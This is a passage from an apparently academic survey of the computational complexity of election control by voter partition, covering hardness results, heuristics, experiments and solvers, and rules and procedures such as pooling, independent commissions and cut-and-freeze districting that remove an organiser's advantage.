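This method solves voter partition under Llull voting in polynomial time for single-peaked electorates, under either tie rule, although the problem is NP-complete in general. A similar method does the same for Condorcet voting. The Llull result also covers maximin, which Maushagen and Rothe later proved resistant for general electorates. It does not cover Copeland voting with half a point for a tie, which can elect only some of the weak Condorcet winners. Brandt and his co-authors explain that the hardness proofs depend on intricate combinations of ballots that a single-peaked electorate cannot produce.

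A polynomial-time algorithm can still be slow. With m candidates and n voters, the published upper limit on the number of tests is about m^4 × n^7, or 10^18 for ten candidates and 100 voters. If each candidate has ten supporters, checking every combination of favourites takes only about 26 billion tests.

Plurality loses its protection for a different reason. On a line, a candidate's first-choice votes depend only on the nearest remaining candidate on each side, because a voter who prefers someone farther away to that candidate also prefers the neighbour in between. *The Shield that Never Was* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues, 2009) proved that control by adding or deleting candidates, which is NP-complete under plurality in general, takes polynomial time when preferences are single-peaked. It proved the same for adding or deleting voters to elect a candidate under approval voting.

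They did not study partition, but the point about neighbours also gives a fast method for voter partition under plurality with ties-promote. The chair tries every pair of winning vote totals for the two groups. For each pair, a candidate's number of supporters determines whether that candidate must, may or cannot reach the final. The chair can decide separately whether to promote each candidate who may reach it, as long as each group has a winner. Since a finalist's votes depend only on the finalists on either side, the chair can build the final from left to right, keeping a table of the partial line-ups in which nobody overtakes c. The Hitting Set proof from the section on ties-promote does not apply here, because its voters cannot all fit on one line.

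### When opinions almost fit the line

No large electorate is perfectly single-peaked, because some voters choose by religion, personality or a second issue. In *The Complexity of Manipulative Attacks in Nearly Single-Peaked Electorates*, Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra (2011) call these voters mavericks and ask how many there can be before an easy method stops working. They study control by adding and deleting, not by partition.

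When the chair adds or deletes voters under approval or Condorcet voting, the problem stays easy as long as the number of mavericks grows no faster than the logarithm of the election's size. The chair can try every choice of mavericks to add or delete, and handle the other voters with a method for single-peaked electorates. With twenty mavericks there are about a million choices, which is manageable. But if one voter in a hundred is a maverick, an electorate of 100,000 has a thousand of them, which is far too many to try every choice.

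For adding or deleting candidates under plurality, the known methods work only for a fixed number of mavericks. The problem becomes NP-complete again if the number of mavericks can grow as fast as some root of the election's size, such as its square root. It is also NP-complete if every voter can rank any one candidate first for personal reasons and must rank only the others consistently with the line.

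Changing the ballots or the chair's options can also make these problems hard again. Menon and Larson (2015), in *Reinstating Combinatorial Protections for Manipulation and Bribery*, found that when voters may rank only their top few candidates, manipulation and bribery become NP-complete again under many rules, even in single-peaked electorates. *Combinatorial Voter Control in Elections* (2014) reports a similar effect when each voter the chair adds brings along a bundle of others.

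All these results concern the worst case. One easy method won't work on an election with a thousand mavericks, but that election isn't necessarily hard to control.

### Settling for a near miss

A fast method can often get close to the best solution of an NP-complete problem. In Vertex Cover, for instance, one can repeatedly pick a line with neither end chosen and choose both ends. Every cover must contain at least one end of each line picked, so the result has at most twice as many points as the smallest cover.

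Some forms of control can also be approximated. Bui and colleagues show that a fast method can find a set of voters whose addition elects c under approval voting. This set is larger than the smallest one that works by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Under plurality, a chair who wants to elect c by deleting as few candidates as possible can delete all of c's rivals. With nine rivals, this deletes at most nine times as many candidates as necessary, so it technically counts as an approximation.

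If a partition problem is NP-complete, no efficient algorithm can reliably approximate the best split that elects c unless P = NP. Any split the algorithm returned would have to elect c, so the algorithm would also solve the original problem. Bui and colleagues prove that this holds whatever quality the chair is trying to optimise, such as making the groups nearly equal or keeping most people in their usual groups.

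This theorem rules out one way around NP-completeness, but only for methods that come with a guarantee. It would not apply to a program that finds a split in 99 of every 100 elections that have one and gives up on the other. The proof only restates the worst-case difficulty, so it adds no evidence about how common hard elections are.

If electing c looks too hard, the chair might also try to elect a second choice or block the candidate who seems worst. Blocking a candidate is easier than electing one under approval and Condorcet voting.

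### Knowing that a split exists

The chair needs an actual split, and finding one can be harder than deciding whether one exists, as with the factoring-based problems mentioned earlier. It can't be easier, because any fast method for finding a split when one exists could also be used to decide whether one exists.

Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Menton (2012), in *Search versus Decision for Election Manipulation Problems*, proved that if factoring large whole numbers is hard, there are voting rules under which a chair can quickly learn that a successful partition exists but cannot quickly find one. Roughly, such a rule could take a large number from the ballots and let c win only if the chair's choices spell out one of its factors other than itself and one. A computer can quickly tell whether such factors exist, and so whether c can win, but if factoring is hard, it cannot quickly find them.

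For control by adding or deleting, under any voting rule, a fast method for deciding whether the chair can succeed also gives a fast way to find the right changes. Suppose a fast method can tell whether deleting at most five candidates would elect c. The chair deletes one candidate and uses the method to check whether at most four more deletions would be enough. If so, the chair continues from there. If not, the chair restores that candidate and tries another.

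Some types of partition also allow a step-by-step search, but in others the chair may be unable to continue. After putting one voter in the first group, the chair needs to know whether the remaining voters can still be split successfully, but the yes-or-no method works only on elections in which no voter has been assigned to a group.

This could in theory protect a rule that the usual classification calls vulnerable, but the rules in these proofs are artificial, and the fast methods for plurality, approval and Condorcet voting all produce the split.

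### How often a shortcut must fail

A heuristic is a method that often works but isn't guaranteed to. A chair who wants to win one election may need only a heuristic, so the protection NP-completeness gives depends on how often fast heuristics fail. *An Atypical Survey of Typical-Case Heuristic Algorithms* (Hemaspaandra and Williams, 2012) describes two theoretical limits on heuristics that apply to every NP-hard problem, and so to every NP-complete partition problem.

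Suppose a polynomial-time heuristic for an NP-hard problem always answers yes or no. If the number of inputs of length n that it gets wrong grows only polynomially with n, then P = NP. If that number is subexponential, meaning that for every ε > 0 it is at most 2^(n^ε) once n is large enough, then the polynomial hierarchy collapses. This hierarchy is a series of increasingly broad classes of problems that begins with P and NP. A collapse would mean that beyond some level the classes are all the same, which most researchers think unlikely. Both results also apply to heuristics that sometimes answer "don't know", if those answers are counted as errors.

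Erdélyi and colleagues point to the second limit in their paper on partition, but they also accept that heuristics often perform well on NP-hard election problems. Both can be true because the theorem concerns the number of errors, not their share of all elections. There are about 10^15,797 possible elections with 100 voters and 100 candidates, so a method that failed on 10^15,000 of them would still be right in all but about one of every 10^797.

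The number of errors also depends on how the problem is encoded. Hemaspaandra and Williams describe padding, which adds a long run of meaningless symbols to every input. The padded problem is still NP-complete, but most strings of a given length lack the right padding, so a heuristic can correctly reject them quickly. For some padded problems, a simple heuristic makes at most 2^√n errors on inputs of length n. At 10,000 bits, that is at most 2^100 errors among 2^10,000 possible inputs.

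These limits also don't show which elections a heuristic gets wrong. It might fail only on strange elections like those in the hardness proofs, or it might also fail on the ones that chairs most want to control. Only experiments with real or realistic ballots can settle that.

A chair has little reason to be deterred even if the program fails, because the attempt takes only some computing time and the chair can still hold the election with an ordinary split. NP-completeness may be a greater obstacle for an auditor who wants to confirm that an election was safe, because the auditor must show that no split works, while the chair needs to find only one that does. Unless NP and coNP are the same class, some safe elections under a resistant rule have no short proof that they are safe.

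## Experiments, solvers and powerful optimisers

In *Control Complexity in Bucklin, Fallback, and Plurality Voting*, Rothe and Schend (2012) ran the first large experiments on NP-hard control problems. They generated 1.8 million elections and gave a program up to ten minutes to find a way of controlling each one.

Rothe and Schend used elections with 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 candidates and any of the same numbers of voters, which makes 36 sizes. For each type of control, they generated 500 elections of each size in two ways. In the first, every voter's ballot was random, with all rankings equally likely. In the second, two random rankings represented two political camps, and each voter was equally likely to copy the first camp's ranking, copy the second's or cast a random ballot. In fallback elections, each ballot also included a random number of approved candidates.

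The program first ruled out some cases where control was impossible. For example, no voter partition can stop a candidate from winning if more than half the voters rank that candidate first. To elect c, the program then sorted the voters by how highly they ranked c and tried different choices of the first group, starting with c's keenest supporters. It stopped when a split worked, when it had tried them all, or when the ten minutes ran out.

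Adding up the 36 sizes gives these results for voter partition:

| Rule and aim | Random: split found | Random: impossible | Random: timed out | Two camps: split found | Two camps: impossible | Two camps: timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality TP, elect c | 22% | 54% | 24% | 4% | 72% | 24% |
| Plurality TP, block c | 88% | 8% | 4% | 36% | 30% | 35% |
| Fallback TP, elect c | 27% | 32% | 41% | 9% | 41% | 50% |
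| Fallback TE, elect c | 65% | 26% | 9% | 15% | 40% | 45% |
| Fallback TE, block c | 93% | 4% | 4% | 62% | 21% | 16% |
| Bucklin TE, elect c | 65% | 26% | 8% | 14% | 42% | 44% |

The experiments omit plurality under TE because a fast exact method already exists. The successes do not seem to include elections that the chair would have won anyway. Direct calculation shows that, with four voters and four candidates, the chair can block a plurality winner under TP in 55% of random elections. The program did so in 276 of 500.

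Blocking a candidate was much easier than electing one, even where both problems are NP-complete. Random ballots also made control easier, which Rothe and Schend attribute to all the candidates having roughly equal support. In the two-camp elections with many candidates, c was usually neither camp's favourite and had few supporters.

Successful splits must be very common in some of these elections. With 128 voters and 128 candidates, the program found a split that made c win under fallback voting with TE in 461 of 500 random elections. It could test only a tiny fraction of each election's roughly 1.7 × 10^38 possible splits in ten minutes.

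Rothe and Schend suggest that the elections used in the hardness proofs are too intricate to occur at random. Nobody knew how hard it was to block a candidate under Bucklin voting with TP, but the program failed to reach an answer in only 3.3% of the random elections.

### Where the time ran out

The timeouts are weak evidence that any particular election was hard. These are the results for electing c under plurality with TP, with eight candidates and random ballots:

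| Voters | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split found | 0 | 94 | 169 | 229 | 256 | 248 |
| Impossible | 500 | 406 | 331 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Timed out | 0 | 0 | 0 | 266 | 244 | 252 |

With eight candidates, the program could test all 32,768 ways to split 16 voters. With 32 candidates, it ran out of time on some 16-voter elections, so it was testing fewer than 70 splits a second. At that speed, testing the 2.1 billion splits of 32 voters would take more than a year. So in elections with 32 or more voters, the program could prove control impossible only through its quick initial checks.

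A better program would have settled many of these cases. Under plurality, voters with the same first choice are interchangeable in the first round, so four candidates and 32 voters give at most 9^4 = 6,561 distinct splits. A computer can test these almost instantly, yet 294 of the 500 random elections of that size timed out. With eight candidates, there are at most 255 possible sets of finalists, and the chair can check each set quickly however many voters there are.

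The same applies to candidate partition, where attempts to elect c timed out in at least half of all cases. In two-camp plurality elections with 16 candidates and at least eight voters, the program found a successful run-off partition under TP in 61 to 80 of each 500 elections and timed out on the rest. But 16 candidates allow only 32,768 run-off partitions, which an efficient program can test within seconds.

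These experiments therefore give a minimum for how often a chair could succeed. Rothe and Schend stress in *Challenges to complexity shields that are supposed to protect elections against manipulation* (2013) that their conclusions depend heavily on the algorithm, and they call for better algorithms and real ballots. Erdélyi and colleagues published the Bucklin and fallback experiments in a journal in 2015.

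### Elections balanced on a knife edge

In many NP-complete problems, cases go from almost always solvable to almost never solvable within a narrow range, and the hardest cases tend to lie there. Rothe and Schend found no such abrupt change in any of their control experiments.

Their survey describes a related study in which Toby Walsh had to construct hard elections on purpose. Suppose candidates a, b and c stand in an election under veto, and voters carry different weights. Opponents with a total weight of 13 veto c. Five manipulators, with weights 3, 4, 5, 6 and 8, want c at least to tie for first place. For that, a and b must each receive vetoes with a total weight of at least 13. The manipulators' weights add up to 26, so they must be split into two groups of 13, as with the five villages in the section on districts.

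If one more voter, with weight 2, vetoes a, the manipulators need only 11 more against a and no longer have to find an exact division. If that voter vetoes c instead, a and b would each need 15, which is more than the manipulators can supply. Walsh found that a single random voter was enough to make the problem easier in larger elections of this kind.

The survey reports similar results for other voting rules. Under the Borda rule, which gives a candidate one point for every candidate ranked lower on a ballot, coordinating several manipulators is NP-complete, but a simple heuristic called Average Fit found the best solution in about 99% of the tested elections. This is only indirect evidence about control, because manipulators can write whatever ballots they need, while a chair has to work with the ballots that voters cast.

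### Real ballots and a commercial solver

An integer-programming solver can do much better than trying one group after another. It repeatedly solves an easier version of the problem, in which the unknowns need not be whole numbers, and uses the answers to rule out many possibilities at once.

Polyakovskiy, Berghammer and Neumann (2014), in *Solving Hard Control Problems in Voting Systems via Integer Programming*, tried this on PrefLib, a public collection of real rankings from elections, sports competitions, web searches and other sources. They asked the commercial solver CPLEX for the smallest number of voters or candidates to delete so that a given candidate would win. All five problems in the table are NP-hard, and the tests used 627 sets of rankings on an ordinary desktop computer:

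| Problem | Slowest case | All 627 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Condorcet, deleting voters | 0.08 seconds | 5.5 seconds |
| Maximin, deleting voters | 28 seconds | 2 minutes |
| Plurality, deleting candidates | 5.4 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Bucklin, deleting voters | 1.6 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Bucklin, deleting candidates | 8.5 hours | 28 hours |

In every case, the solver either found the smallest possible change or proved that no change would work. In a further test, it took at most 3.5 seconds on each of 331 sets of ballots scored by range voting, the largest of which had 299,664 voters and five candidates.

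Most of the elections had few candidates or few voters. Of the 627 sets, 523 had fewer than ten candidates, and those with a hundred or more candidates typically had only four or five voters. The hardness proofs for voter partition need many candidates and many voters. Polyakovskiy and colleagues therefore showed that NP-hardness gave little protection to the real elections in the collection, but they did not show how a solver would perform with hundreds of candidates and thousands of voters.

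They left voter partition for future work, along with SAT solvers, which search for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. The integer program for voter partition in the previous section had one unknown for each ranking, but it can also have one for each voter. Under approval voting, let x_j be 1 if voter j joins the first group and 0 otherwise, and let a_ij be 1 if voter j approves candidate i. For c to win the first group alone and y the second, the sums over all voters j must satisfy

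Σ (a_cj − a_ij) x_j ≥ 1 for every i other than c, and

Σ (a_yj − a_ij)(1 − x_j) ≥ 1 for every i other than y.

The chair would run the solver once for each y with fewer Yes votes than c, and again for plans that involve ties. The conditions closely resemble those that CPLEX handled for deleting voters, but the running times may differ.

### What more computing power adds

If a chair has to try every split, each additional voter doubles the work. A computer that tests a million splits a second can test 86 billion in a day, enough for 37 voters. One a million times faster could handle 57 in the same time. Using ten thousand of the original computers would add only 13 voters, and handling 100 voters in a day would require a computer about 7 × 10^18 times faster than the original.

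Bartholdi and colleagues had this kind of growth in mind when they argued that a large enough election must overwhelm any computer. But their argument depends on the algorithm as well as the computer's speed. If the work grew by 10% with each voter instead of doubling, a computer a million times faster could handle 145 more voters. If the work grew with the cube of the number of voters, the same computer could handle 100 times as many voters.

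### Better heuristics

A heuristic can gain far more than this in elections where many splits work. If one split in ten thousand elects c, a program that tests 50,000 random splits has a 99% chance of finding one that does, however many voters there are. A program that starts with promising splits and improves them step by step, as redistricting programs do, may need far fewer tests.

Heuristics help least where successful splits are extremely rare. In the 55-voter election from the section on ties-promote, the chair had to send exactly the right candidates to the final, and splits that came close to succeeding were of little use in finding one that did. Rothe and Schend's experiments suggest that random elections are rarely like this, but the cases that timed out in those experiments remain unexplained.

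In the two-camp plurality elections with 16 voters and up to 16 candidates, the program completed every search, and in at least 90% of cases no split could elect c. Neither a stronger heuristic nor unlimited computing power would have helped the chair in those cases.

### New algorithms

Unlike more hardware, a new algorithm can change how fast the work grows with the size of the problem. AI systems found several such algorithms in 2026. In November, OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, meaning that the number of arithmetic steps does not depend on how many digits the numbers have. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Sophie Huiberts (2026) describes finding such an algorithm as one of the two big open problems in optimisation.

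This algorithm does not make voter partition easy. A linear program allows fractions, so its solution might put half a voter in each group. Requiring whole voters makes the problem NP-complete. The coefficients in the approval conditions above are only −1, 0 and 1, so long numbers were not the main obstacle.

The algorithm that disproved the exponential time hypothesis in October is closer to the chair's problem, because it solves 3-SAT, which is NP-complete. The chair would first have to translate the election into a 3-SAT formula, which could make the problem much larger. If 100 voters became 10,000 variables, and the work for N variables grew as 2^√N, the chair would still need about 2^100 steps, as many as for trying every split.

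Both results make it riskier to rely on nobody finding a better algorithm, though neither makes a resistant voting rule vulnerable. This is especially true of partition problems, which far fewer people have studied than linear programming or 3-SAT.

### Better forecasts of the ballots

The standard model assumes that the chair knows every ballot, so better forecasting does not make the computational problem easier, but it can make a solution usable. If a chair predicts each of 34 ballots correctly with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, the chance of getting them all right is 3%. At 99% per ballot, it is 71%. Some mistakes would be harmless, but a single one can ruin a split that relies on an exact tie or a one-vote lead.

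For many real organisers, this may be the largest of the four gains. Under plurality with TE, the chair has had a fast way to choose the groups since 1992, so uncertainty about the votes is the only obstacle. Under a resistant rule, the computational obstacle remains even with better forecasts. Hardness could therefore matter more as forecasts improve, if the elections in question are actually hard.

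### What an answer to P versus NP would settle

P versus NP was still open in early December 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Dual proofs of the longstanding 'VP versus VNP' conjecture*. After a run of AI results in complexity theory, Scott Aaronson wrote in a blog post on 25 November that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far". In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, Lance Fortnow (2026) also believes that P ≠ NP, but sees no good approach to a proof and stands by an old prediction: "I won't see a proof in my lifetime by man or machine".

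If P equalled NP, every NP-complete partition problem would have a polynomial-time algorithm, which a chair could use to find a successful split. The distinction between resistant and vulnerable rules would disappear, but immunity would remain because it does not depend on computation. Auditors could also quickly confirm that an election had no successful split.

The algorithm might still be too slow to use, as the published method for single-peaked electorates can be.

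A proof that P and NP differ would show that no polynomial-time method can solve every case of an NP-complete partition problem. Researchers already assume this, so none of the labels would change. The proof would not show that ordinary elections are hard, or even that every method would be impractically slow on a moderately large election. For example, a method that takes n^(log₂ n) steps is slower than polynomial, but for 100 voters it needs about 2 × 10^13 steps, which a computer doing a billion steps a second would finish in under six hours.

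Aaronson and Fortnow therefore disagree about something that matters enormously to complexity theory and rather little to a chair with one election to control.

### The comparison with cryptography

The failure of Merkle and Hellman's code showed one weakness in the comparison that Bartholdi and his co-authors drew with cryptography. A more basic weakness is that election organisers, unlike cryptographers, cannot choose their problems.

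Software makes a key for RSA-2048, a widely used encryption standard, by multiplying two random prime numbers of about 300 digits each. Anyone who can recover the primes can break the key. Cryptographers chose this way of generating keys because they believe that almost every key it produces is hard to break. If computers improve, cryptographers can move to longer keys.

Voters cast the ballots they want, so an organiser cannot make control harder by choosing the distribution of votes, rejecting ballots that are too easy to partition, or adding a thousand candidates. Random ballots would not help either, since Rothe and Schend's program controlled elections with random ballots most easily.

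Cryptography and the study of election control also use different standards of failure. A code would be worthless if an attacker could break it for one key in a hundred, but a control problem can be NP-complete even if a program can control 99 elections in a hundred.

Even carefully chosen hard problems can fail to provide security. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026), the two companies announced that each had separately used unreleased AI models to find mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US post-quantum standards. Both companies brought forward their own move to those standards to the first half of 2027.

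The announcement is not directly relevant to NP-complete problems. Breaking one code usually means solving one special kind of problem, while the belief that P and NP differ rests on much broader experience. But a claim that typical elections are hard to partition would also be an assumption about one special kind of problem, and it has been scrutinised far less than any major encryption standard. Cryptographers also had replacement standards ready, while an organisation whose voting rule lost its protection would have to persuade its members to adopt another.

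### Where hardness can still help

Erdélyi and colleagues call worst-case hardness "at best an indication of security" against control, but even an indication can be useful. If two voting rules are equally good in other respects, choosing the resistant one has no disadvantage and may stop some chairs. Bartholdi and colleagues proposed computational difficulty as one criterion among several for judging voting rules. The experiments weaken that modest proposal less than they weaken their hope that a rule could resist a large computer.

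A resistant rule also requires more of the chair. Under plurality with TE, someone with a list of first choices and a rough idea of the pairwise contests can work out a split by hand. Bartholdi and his co-authors point out that there is apparently no such method for an NP-complete problem. The chair then needs complete, machine-readable ballots and a program to search for a split. This would have stopped most chairs in 1992, but a chair today can ask an AI model to write the program.

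Time limits may give more lasting protection. For the few PrefLib elections with 200 or more candidates, CPLEX needed between two and eight and a half hours to find the smallest set of candidates to delete under Bucklin voting. That is fast enough for a department head with a month to arrange a vote, but too slow for an operator who wants to rig an automated ranking that must appear within a second. The operator could still succeed if any change that works will do, since finding one may be much quicker than finding the smallest.

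## Rules and procedures that remove the chair's advantage

If a voting rule gave the same winners under every split of the voters, a chair would gain nothing from choosing the groups, even with unlimited computing power. Bartholdi and colleagues call this property strong consistency. It requires that, for every split of the voters V into V₁ and V₂,

E(V, E(V₁, C) ∪ E(V₂, C)) = E(V, C),

where E(V, C) is the set of winners when the voters V choose among the candidates C. The left side is the two-stage election, and the right side is the single election.

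A weaker property, consistency, requires only that a candidate who wins in both groups also wins the single election. Plurality is consistent, because a candidate with the most first choices in each group also has the most overall. Condorcet voting is consistent too, because a candidate who beats every rival head-to-head in each group also does so overall. Under either rule, a chair therefore cannot change the result if both groups choose the same winner.

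Neither rule is strongly consistent. In the eight-voter plurality election from the first section, a and c tie when everyone votes together, but the chair can make c the sole winner by dividing a's supporters between the groups.

One simple strongly consistent rule elects every candidate whom at least one voter ranks first. If ties promote, the two groups of voters send exactly these candidates to the final, where they all win again. But this rule produces a sole winner only when every voter has the same first choice, which rarely happens. Research on elections by district has found that rules whose results don't depend on how voters are grouped nearly always have some drawback of this kind.

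### Rules that give the same result on every map

Elections by district normally have no final round, so they need a different definition. *Consistent representative democracy* (Chambers, 2008) studies a property called representative consistency. Each district applies the voting rule to its own votes, and everyone in the district then counts as having voted for its winner. Applying the rule to these new votes must give the same result as applying it to the original ones.

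Majority rule fails this test. In the earlier example with nine towns, a party with four supporters could win two of the three districts, and six of the nine voters would then count as voting for it.

Chambers adds two modest requirements. Unanimity means a candidate wins if everyone votes for them, and anonymity means it does not matter who cast which vote. With two candidates, only two rules meet all three conditions.

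Suppose the rule chooses a when one person votes for a and one for b. In any larger electorate where each candidate has at least one vote, we can put one supporter of each in a district together and give everyone else a district of their own. The pair's district chooses a, so its supporter of b now counts as a voter for a. Representative consistency requires that this leave the overall result unchanged. We can repeat the step until every vote counts for a. By unanimity a then wins, so a must also have won the original election.

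Candidate a therefore wins with one vote out of a million. If the rule instead chooses b in the two-voter election, b can win with a single vote by the same argument.

With any finite number of options, only what Chambers calls partial priority rules meet the three conditions. Under these rules, each voter can veto certain options. For example, a committee choosing among two proposals and the status quo might adopt a proposal only if every member votes for it. The result is then the same however the members are grouped, but any one member can keep the status quo in place.

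In *Gerrymander-proof representative democracies*, Bervoets and Merlin (2011) let each district use its own voting rule and ignored the districts' sizes in the second stage. They required only that a district elect any candidate whom all its voters support. They found that if no regrouping of the voters can change the result, then either the same candidate wins whatever the votes are, or any single voter can overturn a unanimous vote for at least one candidate.

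They then relaxed the requirement so that it applied only to districts with one voter. With two candidates, *a* and *b*, this adds a strange family of "parity rules". Under one of them, *a* wins a district by getting an odd number of votes there, and wins the election by winning an odd number of districts. The district lines do not matter, because *a* wins exactly when *a*'s total number of votes is odd. But if four people all vote for *a*, then *b* wins, and if one of them switches to *b*, then *a* wins.

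Letting districts report a full ranking of the options does not solve the problem. Mori (2026), in *The Impossibility of a Gerrymander-Proof Representative Democracy*, proved that, with four or more options and an unlimited supply of possible voters, no rule for combining rankings satisfies representative consistency and all of the following:

- It treats all voters equally.
- It treats all options equally.
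- It ranks x above y whenever every voter does.

A rule that treats voters unequally can escape the theorem. For instance, if every group adopts the ranking of its most senior member, the most senior person in the whole electorate decides the result no matter how the chair draws the districts.

In an example from Mori, grouping voters into a district changes the result because the district's ranking does not show that one of its two voters has no preference. One voter puts x first and ranks the other options equal, another does the same for y, and a third is indifferent between all of them. Under the Borda rule, x and y tie. If the first and third voters share a district, its ranking puts x first and counts for both of them, so x wins.

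These theorems rely on districts of very unequal size, as in the proof that puts two voters in one district and only one in each of the others. Bervoets and Merlin could extend their two-candidate result to equal districts only when each district has exactly two voters. They report, however, that Gilbert Laffond and Jean Lainé had already shown that direct and two-stage majority voting can give different results when districts are equal in size.

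### Shares and lotteries

*An axiomatic theory of political representation* (Chambers, 2005) avoids the problem by allowing more kinds of result. For any two options, if both get votes and no others do, the same three conditions require either that the result is always the same or that every different division of the votes gives a different result. The second case needs infinitely many possible results, which a list of candidates cannot provide.

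Allocating a legislature's seats in proportion to votes can remove the chair's advantage from drawing districts. If each district reports its vote shares, say 57% to 43%, the average of these reports, weighted by population, is the same on every map. A lottery also works. If the chair draws one ballot at random from the whole electorate, each candidate's chance of winning equals their share of the votes, wherever the district lines are.

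Chambers also showed that a lottery can come as close as one likes to majority rule while remaining immune to gerrymandering. In one version, candidate a has a 99% chance of winning with exactly half the votes, but only a 1% chance with 49%. Suppose candidate a has 60% of the votes in one district and 38% in another of equal size. Candidate a's chance of winning is then 99.2% in the first district's lottery and 0.8% in the second's. The rule converts these chances back into vote shares of 60% and 38% and averages them to 49%, so candidate a's overall chance is 1%.

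Each district appears to make a nearly certain choice, but the decimals encode its exact vote share. The rule is immune to gerrymandering because the districts are still reporting how everyone voted, which they could do more simply by reporting the votes themselves.

### Adding up the ballots

Pooling means combining all the ballots, or summaries of them that add up exactly, before choosing a winner. Under plurality, each group can report how many first choices each candidate received. In the eight-voter election, one group would report 2, 0 and 3 votes for a, b and c, and the other 1, 2 and 0. The totals are 3, 2 and 3 however the voters are split. Under approval voting, the groups can report the number of Yes votes for each candidate, and under Condorcet voting, they can report the vote counts for each pairwise contest.

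Pooling the groups' votes makes voter partition useless even to a chair with perfect information and unlimited computing power, as long as the groups count honestly. It doesn't prevent control by candidate partition, because there all the voters already vote together.

Groups may have good reasons to decide separately, though. Members of a federation may have joined on the condition that each has its own vote, and a district may want a representative chosen by its own voters. *Representation in District-Based Elections* (Aybas, Celebi and Dutt, 2026) studies the second case with two parties. Its family of rules ranges from first-past-the-post, which gives each district to its local winner, to a form of proportional representation. The proportional rule uses the statewide vote to set each party's number of seats, then gives each party the districts where it is strongest.

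On the North Carolina map challenged in *Rucho v. Common Cause*, Republicans won ten of the 13 House seats in 2016 with 53.3% of the vote. Proportional allocation would have given them seven, so three districts that voted Republican would have had a Democratic representative.

Proportional representation is the only rule in the family under which redrawing the districts never changes the number of seats each party wins. First-past-the-post is the only one under which a party that gains votes in some districts and loses none in others always keeps the districts it already had. Under the other rules, a party that gains votes in one district can win that district in place of one it already had.

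The rules in between make gerrymandering harder but still possible. Suppose a party has 62% of the vote in a state with three districts. Under first-past-the-post, it wins all three if the map gives it a majority in each. If the smaller party needed only 40% to win its first district, the larger party would need more than 60% in every district to win all three. If the smaller party needed less than 38%, no map would give the larger party all three.

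### Fixing the groups in advance

An organisation that keeps separate groups can set them before anyone votes. This prevents the chair from choosing the groups based on the ballots, but the chair can still use a forecast of how people will vote. American legislatures, for example, draw their districts before the election using detailed results from earlier ones. In the simulations by De Santis and colleagues, a chair who knew only the general pattern of preferences could usually make any candidate win.

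The chair may also be able to choose among several rules that all look neutral. Dividing a department by surname, birthday or office floor could produce three different winners, so it is safer to fix the rule before anyone knows who the candidates are.

Voters can also regroup themselves while the boundaries stay fixed, which would be pointless under a rule immune to regrouping. Bervoets and Merlin point out that American students can choose to vote in their home state or in the state where they study. In the 2000 presidential election, supporters of Ralph Nader proposed swapping votes with people in other states, and a US appeals court ruled in 2007 that the Constitution protects such swaps.

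### Drawing lots

Random assignment prevents even a chair with a perfect forecast from choosing the groups. It does not make the result independent of them, as the eight-voter election shows. Under plurality with ties-eliminate, counting all the equally likely splits gives these results:

| Winner | A coin toss for each voter | Two random groups of four |
|---|---|---|
| a | 67 of 128 splits (52%) | 23 of 35 splits (66%) |
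| b | 12 (9%) | 9 (26%) |
| c | 21 (16%) | 3 (9%) |
| Nobody | 28 (22%) | 0 |

A chair who could choose the groups could elect any of the three candidates. With random groups, the chair has no control over the result, but the winner still depends on the grouping as well as the ballots. Candidate b, who loses to both rivals in pairwise contests, wins more than a quarter of the time when the groups are equal. This happens when a and c eliminate each other in one group and b wins the other.

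The draw also has to be public and final. A chair who could redraw in private until c won would need about six attempts on average with coin tosses and 12 with groups of four. One safeguard is to assign members by a fixed public formula, like the hash-based assignment of training data described in the next section.

Chance matters much less in large groups. If a state assigned 700,000 voters to each district at random, a party's share in a district would typically differ from its statewide share by about 0.06 percentage points. A party with 51% of the vote would then almost certainly win every district. The other 49% would have no representatives, and voters in each district would share no locality or local interests. If a two-stage election split voters at random into two large groups, both groups would usually elect the candidate who would have won without the split, so the organiser might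 as well hold a single election.

### Independent commissions

Another approach is to give the decision to somebody with less interest in the result. Montana adopted the first independent commission for US House districts in 1974, with two Republicans, two Democrats and an independent chair. *The Fairness of Redistricting Ghost* (Liang and Amenta, 2024) describes the commission's most recent round, when it had to divide the state into two districts. Some proposed maps had one competitive district, and others had two safe Republican ones. The Republicans and Democrats disagreed, so the independent chair decided.

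A commission like this offers no mathematical guarantee and is only as neutral as its deciding member. Liang and Amenta note that some commissions have failed to agree on a map or have ended up in court. Strict instructions do not ensure neutrality either. *Geometry, Inference, Complexity, and Democracy* (2020) explains that rules that do not mention parties, such as drawing as many competitive districts as possible, can still favour one of them.

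Commissions seem to produce maps with more proportional results than a single party does. Aybas and his co-authors compared the maps used in US House elections from 2002 to 2024. Maps drawn by one party's legislators generally departed further from proportional results than those drawn by courts, by non-partisan bodies or under divided party control. The comparison does not prove that commissions caused the difference, since states that adopt them may differ in other ways.

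### I cut, you freeze

Two opposed parties can also divide the work so that neither has to trust the other or a neutral outsider. Two children can share a cake this way if one cuts it and the other chooses a piece. *A partisan districting protocol with provably nonpartisan outcomes* (Pegden, Procaccia and Yu, 2017) adapts this idea to drawing districts. One party draws a complete map. The other picks one district to keep, or "freeze", then redraws the rest and hands the new map back. The parties take turns doing this until every district is frozen.

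Suppose 30 voters must form three districts of ten. Party A has 12 supporters and party B has 18.

1. A proposes districts in which it has 6, 6 and 0 supporters.
2. B freezes the district with no supporters of A, and wins it.
3. The other 20 voters include 12 supporters of A. B puts ten of them in one district and two in the other.
4. A freezes the district where it has all ten voters, which leaves the last one to B.

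A wins one district and B wins two. If A had drawn the map alone, it could have won two districts. If B had, it could have won all three by six votes to four.

When there are many districts and both parties play as well as possible, a party with a share α of the votes wins a share 2α² of the districts if α is at most one half, and 1 − 2(1 − α)² if it is more:

| Party's share of votes | Districts won if it draws the map | If its opponent draws the map | If they take turns |
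|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | 0% | 18% |
| 40% | 80% | 0% | 32% |
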